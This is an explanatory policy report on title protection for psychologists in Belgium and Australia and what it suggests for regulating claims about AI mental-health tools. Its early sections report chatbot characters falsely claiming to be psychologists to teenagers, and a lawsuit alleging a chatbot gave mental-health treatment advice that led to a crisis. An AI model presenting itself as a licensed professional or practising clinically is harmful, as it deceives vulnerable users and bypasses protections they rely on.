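# Protected titles for AI tools in mental health and assessment: what the regulation of psychologists can teach

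## What is a protected title, and what kinds of claim would one control for AI tools?

A protected title is a word or phrase that the law lets only certain people use about themselves, such as "psychologist" in Australia and Belgium. The usual reason for such laws is that patients can seldom judge a practitioner's skill before treatment, and often cannot judge it afterwards, so they rely on the title, which only people on an official list may use. Makers of AI tools for mental health and psychological assessment now use words that encourage the same kind of trust, such as "clinical", "validated" or "safety-certified", but mostly there is no official list of tools that may be described this way. Lawmakers could create one, but whether that would stop misleading marketing depends a good deal on what a title law does.

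In 2021 a woman on Queensland's Sunshine Coast started work for a local psychology clinic and claimed to be a psychologist. She held some qualifications but had never registered. Ahpra, the agency that runs Australia's national scheme for health practitioners, reported in *Fake psychologist fined $8,500* (2023) that she pleaded guilty to three counts of holding herself out as a registered psychologist. This means that she led others to believe she was one, and none of the counts depended on the quality of her therapy.

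In October 2025, the American mental health care company Lyra Health (2025) announced the "first clinical-grade AI" for mental health. George Horvath, a physician and law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told The Verge that the phrase has no specific regulatory meaning, and Lyra did not answer the outlet's request for a definition. The Verge's *‘Clinical-grade AI’* (2025) groups the phrase with "medical-grade" steel and "doctor-formulated" creams. Lyra's product may well be careful, since it works alongside the company's human therapists. But buyers have nowhere to look up what the phrase means, and no title law stops a careless competitor from using it too.

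### From general law to licensing

A range of legal controls lies between these two cases, some much more restrictive than others. The Washington State Legislature's statute *Regulation of Health Professions* ranks several of them and directs lawmakers to choose the least restrictive one that protects the public. Similarly, EU Directive 2018/958 requires member states to consider whether consumer protection or product safety law would be enough before they restrict a profession.

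The lightest control is the general law against deception, which binds every seller. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that in California this includes bans on unfair or fraudulent business practices and on advertising that the seller knows, or should know, to be untrue or misleading. Such laws can apply to any word, but somebody has to show, case by case, what the word led people to believe and that the belief was wrong. A seller of "clinical-grade" software can reply that the phrase only meant that clinicians helped to build it, and a regulator might still have to disprove this to win. A protected title avoids most of this dispute, because the register shows whether the person using the title was registered.

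Under voluntary certification, an outside body sets a standard, checks the products or people put forward, and lets those that pass show its mark. A close example is the digital badge of APA Labs, a unit of the American Psychological Association's sister organisation. APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes more than 450 criteria in six areas. To earn bronze, silver or gold in an area, a product must meet 90% of the criteria that apply to it there, and every one that APA Labs treats as essential. Its overall badge is the lowest of the six. The companies pay for the review. The badge works much like a certification, although Tanya Carlson, who manages the programme, told Spichak (2026), in *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*, that it is "not a certification". She also did not believe that any applicant had ended up without a badge, because companies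 fix the faults that the reviewers find. This improves the products, but it also means that a buyer can learn little from the badge about how hard it is to get. Companies can also lawfully choose not to apply.

Registration means entry on an official public list. It can require very little. Under the Washington statute, a practitioner registers by notifying a state agency of their name, address and kind of work before starting. Elsewhere, people must meet a requirement to join the list, and must be on it to use a title. In Belgium, according to FPS Economy, the federal economy ministry, people may call themselves psychologists only if they hold one of the diplomas named in the law of 8 November 1993 and are on the list of the Commission of Psychologists.

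Title protection reserves a title for people who meet certain conditions, but need not reserve the work. The Belgian ministry says that the 1993 law covers the title and not the practice. Australia's law does the same for psychology. Ahpra's *What's an offence under the National Law?* lists one protected title for the profession, "psychologist". The acts that the law restricts are certain dental procedures, prescribing glasses and contact lenses, and forceful manipulation of the neck, not talking with distressed people for a fee. Under this law, the woman in Queensland could therefore have held much the same conversations as a "counsellor", provided that she did not otherwise suggest she was registered.

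Practice restriction, usually by licensing, is the heaviest control. It limits who may do the work, whatever they call themselves. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI tools that pose as health professionals, distinguishes this from title protection. Where California requires a licence, it protects both the scope of practice and the titles that go with it. The legislature sometimes uses a less restrictive alternative, under which anyone may do the work but only people with a voluntary certification or registration may use the title. The analysis gives "dietician" and "athletic trainer" as examples.

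The difference between protecting a title and regulating a practice matters for chatbots, because a chatbot can do the work without using the title. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health. This complaint is about practice, so if the allegation is right, it would still be right if every reply had begun with a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a doctor.

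Terms vary between statutes, which causes confusion. In Washington, "certification" is a form of state title protection in which a public authority recognises a person's qualifications and that person may then use the word "certified". It is unrelated to private marks like the APA Labs badge. The statute justifies protecting the word by consumers' reliance on the practitioner. It recommends registration where the threat to the public is relatively small, and certification where consumers "may have a substantial basis for relying" on the practitioner.

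### The tools

People rely on AI tools for mental health, including tools that were not designed for it. The clearest examples are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies on nearly any subject. Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a presentation to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues in which 48.7% of participants had used such models for psychological support in the past year, most often for anxiety. This figure is not an estimate for all adults. The makers of these chatbots generally do not claim to have developed them for mental health, so there may be no marketing claim to regulate.

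Role-play characters use the same technology but take on a persona, such as a film hero, a friend or sometimes a therapist. The California Assembly's analysis describes two lawsuits by parents against Character.ai, a company that offers such characters, over teenagers who had talked with characters that claimed to be psychologists. Some of the company's characters had had more than a million conversations. The software can produce a false claim like this during a chat, in words that no one at the company wrote or approved, even if the claim appears in no advertisement.

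Other programs are built specifically for mental health. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) contrasts Woebot, a chatbot described as rules-based and grounded in established theory, with Sonia, which generates its replies and whose makers disclose less. Most such products are marketed as aids to "wellness", with no medical claim. A smaller group, digital therapeutics, are marketed as treatments for a condition; Wright explains that these go through FDA review and need an order from a licensed provider. An FDA briefing paper for the same committee puts most commercial mental-health products in the wellness group, which the agency has neither reviewed nor authorised. According to the FDA's summary of the committee's November 2025 meeting, an official said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices,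 none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, told the agency that anyone could currently build an app and sell it as an AI therapist.

The last kind is software that screens, diagnoses or scores people. It might estimate from a questionnaire or a voice recording how likely someone is to have depression, or rate a job applicant's personality. A clinic, school or employer usually buys it, and the person it scores may never see the sales material. The most important word in this market is "validated". People who build psychological tests use it fairly precisely, to mean that evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score, for a particular use, with a particular group of people. Advertisers often use it without specifying any of these.

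### Three kinds of claim

The disputed words make different kinds of claim, and a rule that suits one kind may be useless for another. An identity claim is a statement or sign that a tool is, or is run by, a licensed professional, such as the heading "Dr Anna Reed, licensed clinical psychologist" on a chat window in which software writes every reply. An evidence claim is a statement that a tool has been shown to work or to be safe, such as "Clinically validated to reduce anxiety in 14 days." An approval claim is a statement that an outside body has checked the tool, such as a gold seal on an app's download page reading "Certified safe for mental health".

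The three claims need different evidence to check. For "Dr Anna Reed", one needs to know only whether a person of that name holds a licence and is typing. For the anxiety app, one needs a study, including who took part and what the app was compared with, and one needs to know whether the company has changed the software since. For the gold seal, one needs to know which body issued it, how thorough its check was, and whether the company owns it. The American Psychological Association's advisory combines all three in one complaint about technologies that claim to offer "therapy" or to be licensed although they have no clinical validation and have not gone through a formal approval process. That is reasonable in a warning to the public, but a law would need to treat the three claims separately.

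A single marketing term can make more than one kind of claim. "Clinical-grade" is mainly an evidence claim, but "grade" suggests that somebody assessed the product, which is an approval claim, and "clinical" calls a clinician to mind. "AI therapist" admits to being software while borrowing the name of a human job. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that the makers of Earkick, an app whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided the word "therapist". They adopted it after users began to write it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches, then backed away from therapy and medical terms again in September 2025. In Australia, a title law would have done little to prevent this, because neither "therapist" on its own nor "counsellor" is a protected title, though the wider offence of holding out might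 cover a description that implied registration.

### Titles kept from AI and titles that AI can earn

For AI tools, protecting a title can mean two opposite things. A legislature can reserve a word for humans, so that no AI tool may use it, however well the tool performs. Or it can let AI tools use a word only if they pass a set check, which makes the word an earned title.

California has taken the first course for the names of health professions. Its attorney general advised in January 2025 that only humans hold medical licences there, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), approved that October, applies the existing title protections to companies that develop or deploy AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) traces such prohibitions back to 1980 and to the worry that malicious people would exploit others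 by "appropriating a trusted title". A rule of this type is easy to apply because it treats all software the same way, so nobody has to test individual products.

The second course has its advocates too. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license clinical AI, while a bill before the US Congress would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes "digital boards" that would receive complaints, put an AI system on probation, require patches, suspend or revoke its licence, and keep a public database of the models they had disciplined. Such a licence would control whether a tool may practise, as well as what it may be called. A milder version would control only the wording,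 so that only companies whose tools had passed could call them "safety-certified". California already does this for physicians, who may call themselves "board certified" only if a member board of the American Board of Medical Specialties has certified them.

A title that AI tools could earn would need more new law than one reserved for people. The EU directive ties a protected title to "a specific professional qualification", and Washington's statute gives its certificates to individuals who have met certain prerequisites. Software doesn't hold professional qualifications, so someone would have to write a standard, test products against it, decide how long approval lasts as the company updates the product, and withdraw the title when the product gets worse. Barring AI tools from using a title requires none of that, but it covers only identity claims. It wouldn't change whether an app with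 no study behind it can lawfully be called "clinically validated".

The two policies can also conflict. Suppose a state forbids AI tools from implying that a clinician is answering, but allows tools that pass a check to be labelled "clinical". A user who sees "clinical" above a chat window may conclude that a clinician is answering, and the state would have approved the label that misled them.

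## How does Belgium protect the title of psychologist?

The drafters of Belgium's Act of 8 November 1993 deliberately protected the title of psychologist rather than the work, and nine years of parliamentary papers record their reasons. Later laws added disciplinary bodies, elected governance and, for clinical psychology and psychotherapy, restrictions on practice.

### From the bill of 1984 to the Act of 1993

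On 12 July 1984 Senator Gijs and several colleagues introduced a bill to protect psychologists' title and professional secrecy. Gijs (1984) explained in *Proposition de loi protégeant le titre et le secret professionnels du psychologue* that some 4,000 to 5,000 graduates in psychology or a related subject were then working in Belgium, mostly in companies, clinics, school guidance centres and research. An Act of 11 September 1933 already punished people who falsely suggested that they held a particular university degree. But "psychologist" was the name of an occupation, so anyone could use the title and hold consultations.

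Gijs chose to protect the title without reserving the work, mainly because a reservation would be difficult for the courts to apply. To convict someone of practising psychology unlawfully, a judge would need a legal definition of psychology, and Gijs expected any definition to be vague and complicated because the field was changing quickly and overlapped with others. It is much easier to establish whether someone has used a particular word. He also wanted to leave room for competition by letting people without the diploma continue or start the same activity, as long as they did not use the title. He did not want a professional order like those of doctors and lawyers, because about 95% of psychologists were employees and proposing one would have revived an old quarrel about corporatism.

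The Senate passed the bill on 6 June 1985, and the Chamber of Representatives sent it back with substantial amendments on 24 July 1986. According to Leclercq (1993), who reported on the *Projet de loi protégeant le titre de psychologue* (the bill protecting the title of psychologist) for a Senate committee, it then stalled for years because people with psychology diplomas from colleges below university level wanted to keep the title they were already using, and university graduates objected. The committee could finish its work only after the university graduates gave way, shortly before July 1993. Under the compromise, college graduates could keep the title if they had three years of relevant work experience, or four if they had studied in the evening, and applied within a year of the law's taking effect.

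Nelis-Van Liedekerke's (1993) report on the same *Projet de loi protégeant le titre de psychologue* for a committee of the Chamber recorded a unanimous vote. The minister told the committee that the law would protect trained professionals and, above all, the people who used their services. But the long delay had been over which practitioners would get the title. The chapter on secrecy had also been dropped, so the Act guaranteed a psychologist's education but set no rules of conduct. The official gazette published it on 31 May 1994.

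### What the Act requires and forbids

Article 1 requires a university degree in psychology, another diploma that the article names, or a foreign diploma that the competent authority has declared equivalent. Nelis-Van Liedekerke would have preferred wording that allowed for changes in course names. The rule covers employees, civil servants and the self-employed, and according to FPS Economy it applies even where psychology is only a sideline.

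A 2002 case shows how strictly the diploma rule works. The applicant in the Cour d'arbitrage's *Arrêt n° 136/2002* (2002), a ruling of what is now Belgium's Constitutional Court, had a special degree in labour studies with a section on organisation and social psychology. By his own account, he had also practised psychology for about fifteen years in a marriage and family counselling centre. The authorities turned him down twice. The transitional rule that gave credit for experience applied only to college diplomas, and his came from a university. Another rule covered university diplomas that Article 1 had overlooked, but only those from faculties and institutes of psychology and education, and his institute taught labour studies. Neither rule required anyone to assess how well he did the work. The government defended the restriction to psychology and education by pointing out that many faculties,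 such as law, teach some psychology without training psychologists.

Under Article 2, the Commission of Psychologists, an independent body that the Act created, keeps the official list. Gijs had stressed that the Commission would have to register anyone who met the diploma condition. He also expected the list to make prosecutions easier, since it would settle whether a suspect had the right to the title. Today anyone can search the list by name on the Commission's website.

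The 1984 bill covered every title containing the noun "psychologist", including compound titles. Lagae (1985), in the Senate committee's report on the *Proposition de loi protégeant le titre et le secret professionnels du psychologue*, gave "industrial psychologist" as an example. In 1986 an amendment by the deputy Lenaerts removed this wording. *Projet de loi protégeant le titre de psychologue* (Lenaerts and Baldewijns, 1986) explained that assistant psychologists, clinical psychologists and others could keep their full titles, while the word on its own would be reserved for university graduates. The 1993 bill had the shorter wording, and so did Article 1 as the court quoted it in 2002. Yet the Commission des Psychologues now tells applicants that compound titles such as "clinical psychologist" and "neuropsychologist" also require registration. This is sensible, because clients are unlikely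 to guess that a longer title guarantees less. But as an interpretation of the Act it probably depends on Article 9, because Lenaerts's justification for the amendment supports the opposite interpretation.

Article 9 contains the main offence. The July 1993 text, in the Chambre des Représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi protégeant le titre de psychologue* (1993), punishes people without the diploma who use the title or any distinctive sign likely to mislead others about their right to it. An impostor can therefore commit the offence without using the word "psychologist", which makes it close to the Australian offence of holding out. A person who honestly offers services as a "coach" does not commit it, and it is unsettled whether it applies to a company whose chatbot presents itself as a psychologist. Article 10 is more lenient towards people who have the diploma but have not registered.

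The 1993 text set fines of 200 to 1,000 francs under Article 9 and 100 to 500 francs under Article 10. Belgian criminal law multiplies these nominal amounts by a surcharge, so an offender would have paid much more. A conviction also brings a criminal record, according to the Commission of Psychologists' *The title of psychologist*.

The Commission of Psychologists does not impose these penalties itself. It says that when it receives a report of misuse, it contacts the person to verify the facts and sends a formal warning if the report is correct. If the person ignores the warning, the Commission may file a complaint with the public prosecutor, so an impostor who stops when warned may never go to court.

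### Discipline and elected governance

For its first twenty years, the protected title came with no disciplinary system. Clients who felt badly treated, or whose psychologist had broken a confidence, could only go to court, and *Tuchtrecht voor psychologen in België* (2013) notes that judges hardly ever ruled against psychologists in such matters. The Act of 21 December 2013 created a Disciplinary Council and a Council of Appeal within the Commission, and a code of ethics took effect on 26 May 2014. The code covers professional secrecy, which the 1984 bill had tried to regulate, as well as dignity, responsibility, integrity and competence.

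The Disciplinary Council accepts a complaint only if it is about a registered psychologist, concerns events since the code took effect, and involves either the psychologist's professional activity or conduct that could affect it. The Council can issue a warning, suspend the right to use the title or remove the person from the list, but it cannot award compensation. Clients who would rather settle a dispute can ask for mediation, and the Commission pays up to €250 of the cost.

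Before the 2014 amendment, the title meant that the holder had a certain diploma. Since then, it has also meant that the holder is answerable to a disciplinary body. But the heaviest sanction is still the loss of the title, and the 1993 Act itself does not prevent someone the Council has removed from the list from continuing the same work under another title.

Under the Act of 16 May 2024, psychologists elect their representatives on the Commission directly. Under the 1993 text, its members represented recognised professional federations, and the King appointed an appeal court judge to preside. Federation representatives still made up the plenary assembly in 2024, and a lawyer chaired it, according to the Commission des Psychologues' *Rapport annuel 2024*. In the first election, in March 2025, 42 candidates stood for twelve seats, with six seats for clinical psychologists and two each for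 school, research and workplace psychologists. The new assembly then chose the first psychologist to serve as the Commission's president.

The Commission of Psychologists' *Protection of the title* gives two aims for the law, to protect the profession and to protect clients. Pursuing impostors mostly serves both aims, because impostors harm both groups. The aims may conflict when a psychologist is at fault, because psychologists elect, chair and fund the Commission, which could be tempted to treat a colleague leniently. The disciplinary chambers have some protection against this because a judge or an experienced lawyer presides over each one. The 2024 Act also gave each chamber of the Disciplinary Council a legal assessor to help investigate cases, although the government had not yet settled the details by royal decree at the time of the Commission's report for 2025.

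### Restrictions on practice since 2016

Thirty years after Gijs called psychology too hard to define for a criminal court, the government proposed to restrict the practice of clinical psychology to people recognised by the health minister (Chambre des Représentants de Belgique, *Projet de loi réglementant les professions des soins de santé mentale*, 2014). The rules took effect on 1 September 2016 and are now part of an Act of 10 May 2015 on the health care professions.

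According to FPS Public Health, the federal health ministry, recognition as a clinical psychologist requires a university degree in clinical psychology with at least five years of full-time study. People with other psychology degrees could qualify if they had graduated before September 2016 and had three years of clinical experience. Clinical psychologists also need a visa, a licence from the ministry. The rules originally also required supervised on-the-job training, with exemptions for people already practising, but the Commission's report for 2025 refers to its abolition.

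Psychotherapy is regulated differently. The law treats it as a form of treatment, so there is no register of psychotherapists. New entrants must be doctors, clinical psychologists or clinical educationalists (specialists in learning and behavioural difficulties). They must also have completed further training worth 70 European study credits, a little over a year of full-time study, and two years of supervised practice. The rules were less strict for people already in the field, but those without a health care qualification could work only under an autonomous practitioner's supervision. According to the European Association for Psychotherapy, the Constitutional Court suspended two articles of these rules, and this allowed existing psychotherapists to continue working autonomously whatever their original diploma.

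Belgium therefore protects the title for all psychologists and restricts practice in part of the field. A newcomer with no relevant diploma can no longer treat patients with psychotherapy under another name, as Gijs's bill would have allowed. For psychologists in companies, schools and research, the 1993 Act still governs the title, and the work remains open to people without it.

The Commission keeps the list and enforces the code of ethics, while the health authorities grant permission to practise. When the government proposed its 2024 reform, the Flemish association of clinical psychologists (VVKP) objected in a letter to two ministers, *Wijziging van de wet van 8 november 1993* (2024), that the bill still did not settle how the two systems should be connected. This matters for clients because a clinical psychologist who loses the title through a ruling does not automatically lose the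 licence. In 2025 the Commission took first steps towards working with the "commission de contrôle", the federal body that supervises health care practice.

The title law also affected what universities taught. *De wet op de ggz-beroepen gewijzigd!* (2016) reports that after 1993 those running the French-language courses in special education chose to merge them into psychology degrees. When the government later needed a representative body of French-speaking clinical educationalists for its new advisory council, there was none.

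### The Commission's figures for 2025

The Commission des Psychologues' *Rapport annuel 2025* lists 18,545 registered psychologists, up from 10,661 in 2015. The Commission accepted 1,555 new entries during the year, 1,483 of them with Belgian diplomas, and refused one application, from someone with a foreign diploma. The list grew by 458, so about 1,100 people must have left it.

A single refusal suggests that the check is narrow, but it does not prove that it is lax. People can find out beforehand whether their degree counts, and those without one have little reason to apply. A Belgian diploma is almost enough to qualify, and the Commission relies on the universities to judge applicants' ability. Psychologists pay €95 a year to renew, with no new test of competence. These limited checks keep the scheme cheap to run, and in 2024 the Commission had staff equivalent to 6.5 full-time posts.

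Once psychologists are registered, control comes mainly through complaints. The Disciplinary Council opened 223 files in 2025, more than in any earlier year and about one for every 83 registered psychologists. Its Dutch-speaking chamber found 46 complaints inadmissible and decided 35 files on the substance, finding a breach of the code in 14. Its French-speaking chamber found 36 complaints inadmissible and decided 74 files on the substance, finding a breach in 33. The Dutch-speaking chamber gave eleven warnings and one finding of guilt without a further penalty. The report does not break down the French-speaking chamber's decisions in this way.

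The main subjects were work with minors and parental consent, confidentiality, report writing, professional attitude and impartiality. A client or parent can notice problems in these areas and object to them. A psychologist who is discreet and polite but ineffective might never come before the Council, so the figures provide little evidence about whether registered psychologists' treatment works.

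The Council can judge only people on the list, so impostors fall outside this system. In 2025 the Commission's ethics service logged 694 telephone calls, 21 of them about people using the title illegally or practising without qualifications. Some of those 21 calls may have concerned the same person or been mistaken. The annual report omits how many warnings the Commission sent, how many cases it passed to prosecutors and whether any court convicted anyone. It is therefore hard to know how much of the Act's effect comes from the threat of a fine and how much from the public list, where clients can check whether someone is registered.

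## How does Australia's national register control who may claim to be a psychologist?

Australia protects the title of psychologist but, unlike Belgium, does not reserve any work for psychologists. It relies on one national register, with registration that psychologists must renew each year, and on criminal offences that carry up to three years in prison. A national agency prosecutes these offences and publishes the results, so there is more evidence than in Belgium about what happens to people who misuse the title.

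### One law and one register

Until 2010, each Australian state and territory registered its own psychologists. They then moved the health professions to a common scheme under the National Law, a schedule to the Queensland Government's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law Act 2009*. The other states and territories apply this text as their own law and can modify it. Western Australia, for instance, now does so under a 2024 Act, according to the Western Australian Government's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law (Western Australia)*.

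The national scheme began in mid-2010. When Western Australia joined on 18 October, all the country's psychologists were on a single register for the first time, according to the Psychology Board of Australia's *Statistics*. Clients can now check a psychologist without knowing which state's board to ask, and a ban applies nationwide.

The Psychology Board of Australia sets the profession's standards and decides who may register. Ahpra keeps the register for this board and those of the other professions, receives complaints and prosecutes offences, although New South Wales and Queensland also have their own complaints bodies. Ahpra's *Annual report highlights workforce growth and stronger safeguards in changing health sector* (2025) reports 959,858 registered practitioners at the end of June 2025. The Psychology Board of Australia's *2024/25 annual summary* gives the number of psychologists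 among them as 50,409, or 5.3%.

### A psychologist's career under the scheme

A student who wants to use the title must first complete training that the Board has approved. On one route, known as "5+1", she studies for five years, spends a sixth in a supervised internship and passes a national exam. She holds provisional registration during the internship, and after two renewals the Board may refuse another.

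People with general registration may call themselves psychologists. According to the Psychology Board of Australia's *Title protection and scope*, this assures clients that the psychologist meets the minimum level of competence for safe practice. Psychologists may use a title tied to an area of practice, such as "clinical psychologist", only if the Board has endorsed their registration for that area, which requires a further qualification. The Board expects psychologists to offer only the services they can show they are competent to provide, but it does not give them a list of permitted treatments.

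This training takes a long time, and Australia is short of mental health workers. Clients who can't find a psychologist may go to someone who never trained as one. In March 2025 the Board began a government-funded review of whether a single, shorter and more practical course could lead to general registration.

A psychologist must renew her registration every twelve months by paying a fee and signing a statement that she has no impairment, has practised recently enough, has completed the required continuing education and has not worked without insurance. She must also disclose any new criminal history, any complaint to a regulator, and any loss of the right to work at a hospital because of her conduct, performance or health. The Board may refuse renewal if she skipped the education or insurance or made a false statement. She must report some events sooner. For example, she has seven days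 to tell the Board if the police charge her with an offence punishable by twelve months or more in prison.

These renewal checks rely mostly on the psychologist's own statements. The Board can audit those statements and obtain criminal history reports, but she doesn't have to sit another exam or show that her clients get better. Renewal does at least require every psychologist to confirm each year that certain facts are still true.

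Since 1 December 2025, registered psychologists have had to follow a new code of conduct, the first the Psychology Board of Australia has written itself. The code includes relevant principles from a code shared by several health professions, and makes cultural safety for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples part of the standard. New professional competencies took effect on the same day.

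Anyone can complain about a psychologist to Ahpra, which calls complaints "notifications". Other registered practitioners must do so if they come to believe, in the course of their work, that the psychologist has practised while intoxicated by alcohol or drugs, engaged in sexual misconduct connected with her practice, or put the public at risk through an impairment or a serious departure from professional standards. An exception applies to a practitioner who learns this while treating the psychologist.

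Australian regulators received 1,549 notifications about 1,148 psychologists, or 2.3% of the profession, in 2024/25. Ahpra received 895 of the notifications, and 72.4% of those came from patients, relatives or other members of the public. Clinical care was the most common subject, at 21.7%, ahead of communication and documentation. In Belgium, the main subjects were matters such as parental consent, confidentiality and report writing, though the Australian and Belgian bodies may sort complaints differently.

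Most notifications about psychologists end without a sanction. Ahpra closed 802 that year and took no further regulatory action on 68.7% of them, including cases where the psychologist had already dealt with the problem. It imposed conditions or accepted an undertaking in 7.9%. Only 2.5%, or about 20 notifications, led to suspension, cancellation or disqualification.

The regulators can restrict a psychologist before a case is over, and they took 31 such immediate actions in psychology in 2024/25. According to Ahpra's *Legal action*, only a tribunal can cancel a practitioner's registration, disqualify someone from applying again, or prohibit them from using a title or providing a particular health service. Gippsland Times' *Psychologist hit with six-year ban for misconduct* (2026) reports one such ban, in a case about sexual relationships. Breaching a prohibition order is a crime, so a tribunal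 can stop a banned psychologist from doing similar work as a "counsellor", although anyone else may do that work.

### What the law forbids

Section 113 of the National Law makes it an offence for unregistered people to "knowingly or recklessly" use the protected title "psychologist" in a way that could reasonably lead others to believe they are registered. Recklessness means, roughly, that they were aware of the risk and went ahead anyway. An actor who plays a psychologist on stage therefore doesn't commit the offence, and someone who honestly doesn't know that their registration has lapsed probably doesn't either.

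The section applies whether the title is used alone or with other words, and in any language. It therefore covers compound titles, whose status Belgium's parliament left unclear when it dropped them from its bill in 1986. The Psychology Board of Australia's *Woman fined for holding out as a psychologist* (2018) describes a vocational adviser in Victoria who had never registered but called herself a "provisional psychologist" in a job application, in her email signature and on business cards. The court fined her $4,500 without recording a conviction and ordered her to pay $7,500 in costs (all amounts in this section are in Australian dollars).

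Section 116 contains the offence of holding out, which does not require the use of a protected word. An unregistered person commits it by knowingly or recklessly using any "title, name, initial, symbol, word or description" that people could reasonably understand to mean that the person is a health practitioner or is qualified to practise a health profession. A false registration number or a direct claim to be registered would be enough.

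Both sections also cover a person or company that makes the false claim about someone else. Hospital + Healthcare's *Unregistered dentist convicted, receives $50K in fines and costs* reports that a New South Wales court fined a dental company $11,250 for presenting its unregistered owner as qualified, in addition to the owner's fines. But the sections concern false claims about a person, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a company whose chatbot claims to be a psychologist.

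The maximum penalty for either offence is three years in prison, a fine of $60,000, or both for an individual, and a fine of $120,000 for a company. Before 2019 the maximum fines were $30,000 and $60,000 respectively, with no prison term. The higher penalties apply to offences committed after 1 July 2019, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Fake doctor convicted and fined in Victoria*. At first they did not apply in Western Australia or to advertising offences, according to the same publication's *Jail and hefty fines for fake practitioners*.

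Section 133 covers advertising and bears most directly on claims about what a treatment can do. It prohibits advertising a regulated health service in a way that is false, misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead. It also prohibits testimonials, claims that create an unreasonable expectation of benefit, and encouragement to use services unnecessarily. The section doesn't include the words "knowingly or recklessly", so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the advertiser knew the claim was misleading. The maximum fines are now the same as for the title offences, but section 133 carries no prison term, although Ahpra's summary of penalties groups advertising with the offences that do.

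In *Why psychologists can't clearly say what they're trained to do*, registered psychologist Tess Nikitenko complains that these rules stop psychologists from saying they "specialise" in trauma or publishing testimonials, while unregistered coaches freely advertise outcomes and client reviews. Clients probably do see this difference. But section 133 applies to any "person", and it defines a regulated health service as one that health practitioners provide or usually provide, so a coach who offers to treat trauma might well be covered. Ahpra considered 107 new advertising complaints in 2024/25, and most were about companies or unregistered people. Enforcement may partly explain the difference, because a registered psychologist who breaks the rules also risks discipline, while a coach has no registration to lose.

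The law is usually gentler with registered practitioners who exaggerate their status. A psychologist who falsely claims an endorsement, or a nurse who claims to be a psychologist, does not commit a crime under sections 117 and 119 but can face disciplinary action.

Before 2023, the protected title for doctors was "medical practitioner", so a registered doctor without specialist surgical training could use the title "cosmetic surgeon", which patients could easily misunderstand. Section 115A now allows doctors to call themselves surgeons only if they are registered specialists in surgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, or ophthalmology, or belong to another class that the law recognises. Other doctors who knowingly or recklessly use the word face up to three years in prison. Dentists, and members of other professions whose own rules allow the word, may still use it. Lawmakers added this restriction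 about thirteen years after Australia's title list came into force, although many patients probably trusted the word "surgeon" more than "medical practitioner".

### Two false psychologists

Ahpra's first criminal prosecution, which ended in January 2014, was of a woman in Western Australia who pleaded guilty to using the title "psychologist" and to claiming that she was registered. According to Dental Community's *First National Law offence prosecution results in guilty verdict* (2014), she had not been registered for several years. The court fined her $10,000 for each offence, a third of the maximum at the time.

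The charges did not depend on whether she had once had the right training. Once a psychologist's registration ends, she is in the same legal position as someone who never studied psychology. She may still know how to do the work, but her clients have no regulator to complain to, and nobody checks that she is insured or keeping up to date.

In the second case, a woman in New South Wales who was tutoring a girl in maths online told the girl's mother in June 2022 that she was also a qualified psychologist. The mother needed a cognitive assessment to apply for support at school and for funding from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), the government programme that pays for disability support, so she asked the tutor for one. The tutor assessed the girl online and charged $800 for a report that described the tutor as a "Clinical Psychologist" and gave a registration number. She later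 sent a second copy with a different cover page and lodged it with the agency that runs the NDIS. Ahpra's *Fake psychologist convicted after providing NDIS assessment* (2025) reports that she had never registered and was not eligible to.

A registered psychologist who worked with the school doubted the quality of the reports, checked the register and did not find the woman's name. When challenged, the woman falsely claimed that she had just reapplied for registration after surviving terminal cancer. She pleaded guilty in January 2025 to one count of holding herself out as a registered psychologist and one of describing herself as a psychologist. In May the magistrate sentenced her to 18 months' imprisonment, to be served in the community, and ordered her to refund the $800 and pay $2,000 in costs.

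A search of the register was enough to settle the matter within minutes, but nobody searched it until they had a reason to. By then the school and the funding agency both had the report. The false number may also have delayed suspicion, because it looks like proof to anyone who doesn't check it. The woman was caught because her report was poor, and a more skilful impostor might have escaped notice for longer. Nearly three years passed between the assessment and the sentence.

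### Enforcement in figures

Ahpra received 474 complaints about possible criminal offences in 2024/25, 13.3% fewer than the year before. Of these, 74.1% were about the use of titles or claims to registration. Psychology accounted for 104 complaints. If both figures were counted in the same way, this is about 22% of the total, although psychologists make up 5.3% of registered practitioners. This may be because an impostor needs no equipment or medicines to pass as a psychologist. The figures don't show how many of the 104 complaints were well founded.

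Few complaints end in court. Ahpra closed 416 offence complaints during the year, while the courts completed 15 prosecutions. Fourteen ended in a finding of guilt and one in an acquittal after a trial. Another 12 were still under way at the end of June. Some of the convictions were for offences other than misusing titles. For example, one company had failed to hand over information, and one person had obstructed an inspector during a search.

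Ahpra resolves most cases through what it calls an educative approach. According to its guide to the offences, it assesses each complaint for risk and closes those of low or moderate risk once the person complies. An inspector investigates the more serious ones. Ahpra prosecutes only if doing so is in the public interest and there is a reasonable prospect of conviction. Somebody who removes "psychologist" from a website after a first letter is therefore seldom prosecuted, much as in Belgium.

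This is a sensible use of a small number of prosecutions if the people who receive letters stop using the title. Ahpra doesn't report how many of them start again, so it is difficult to judge how well education works. Prosecution is no longer rare, however. Ahpra (2023) counted 100 completed prosecutions across all professions between January 2014 and May 2023, or about eleven a year.

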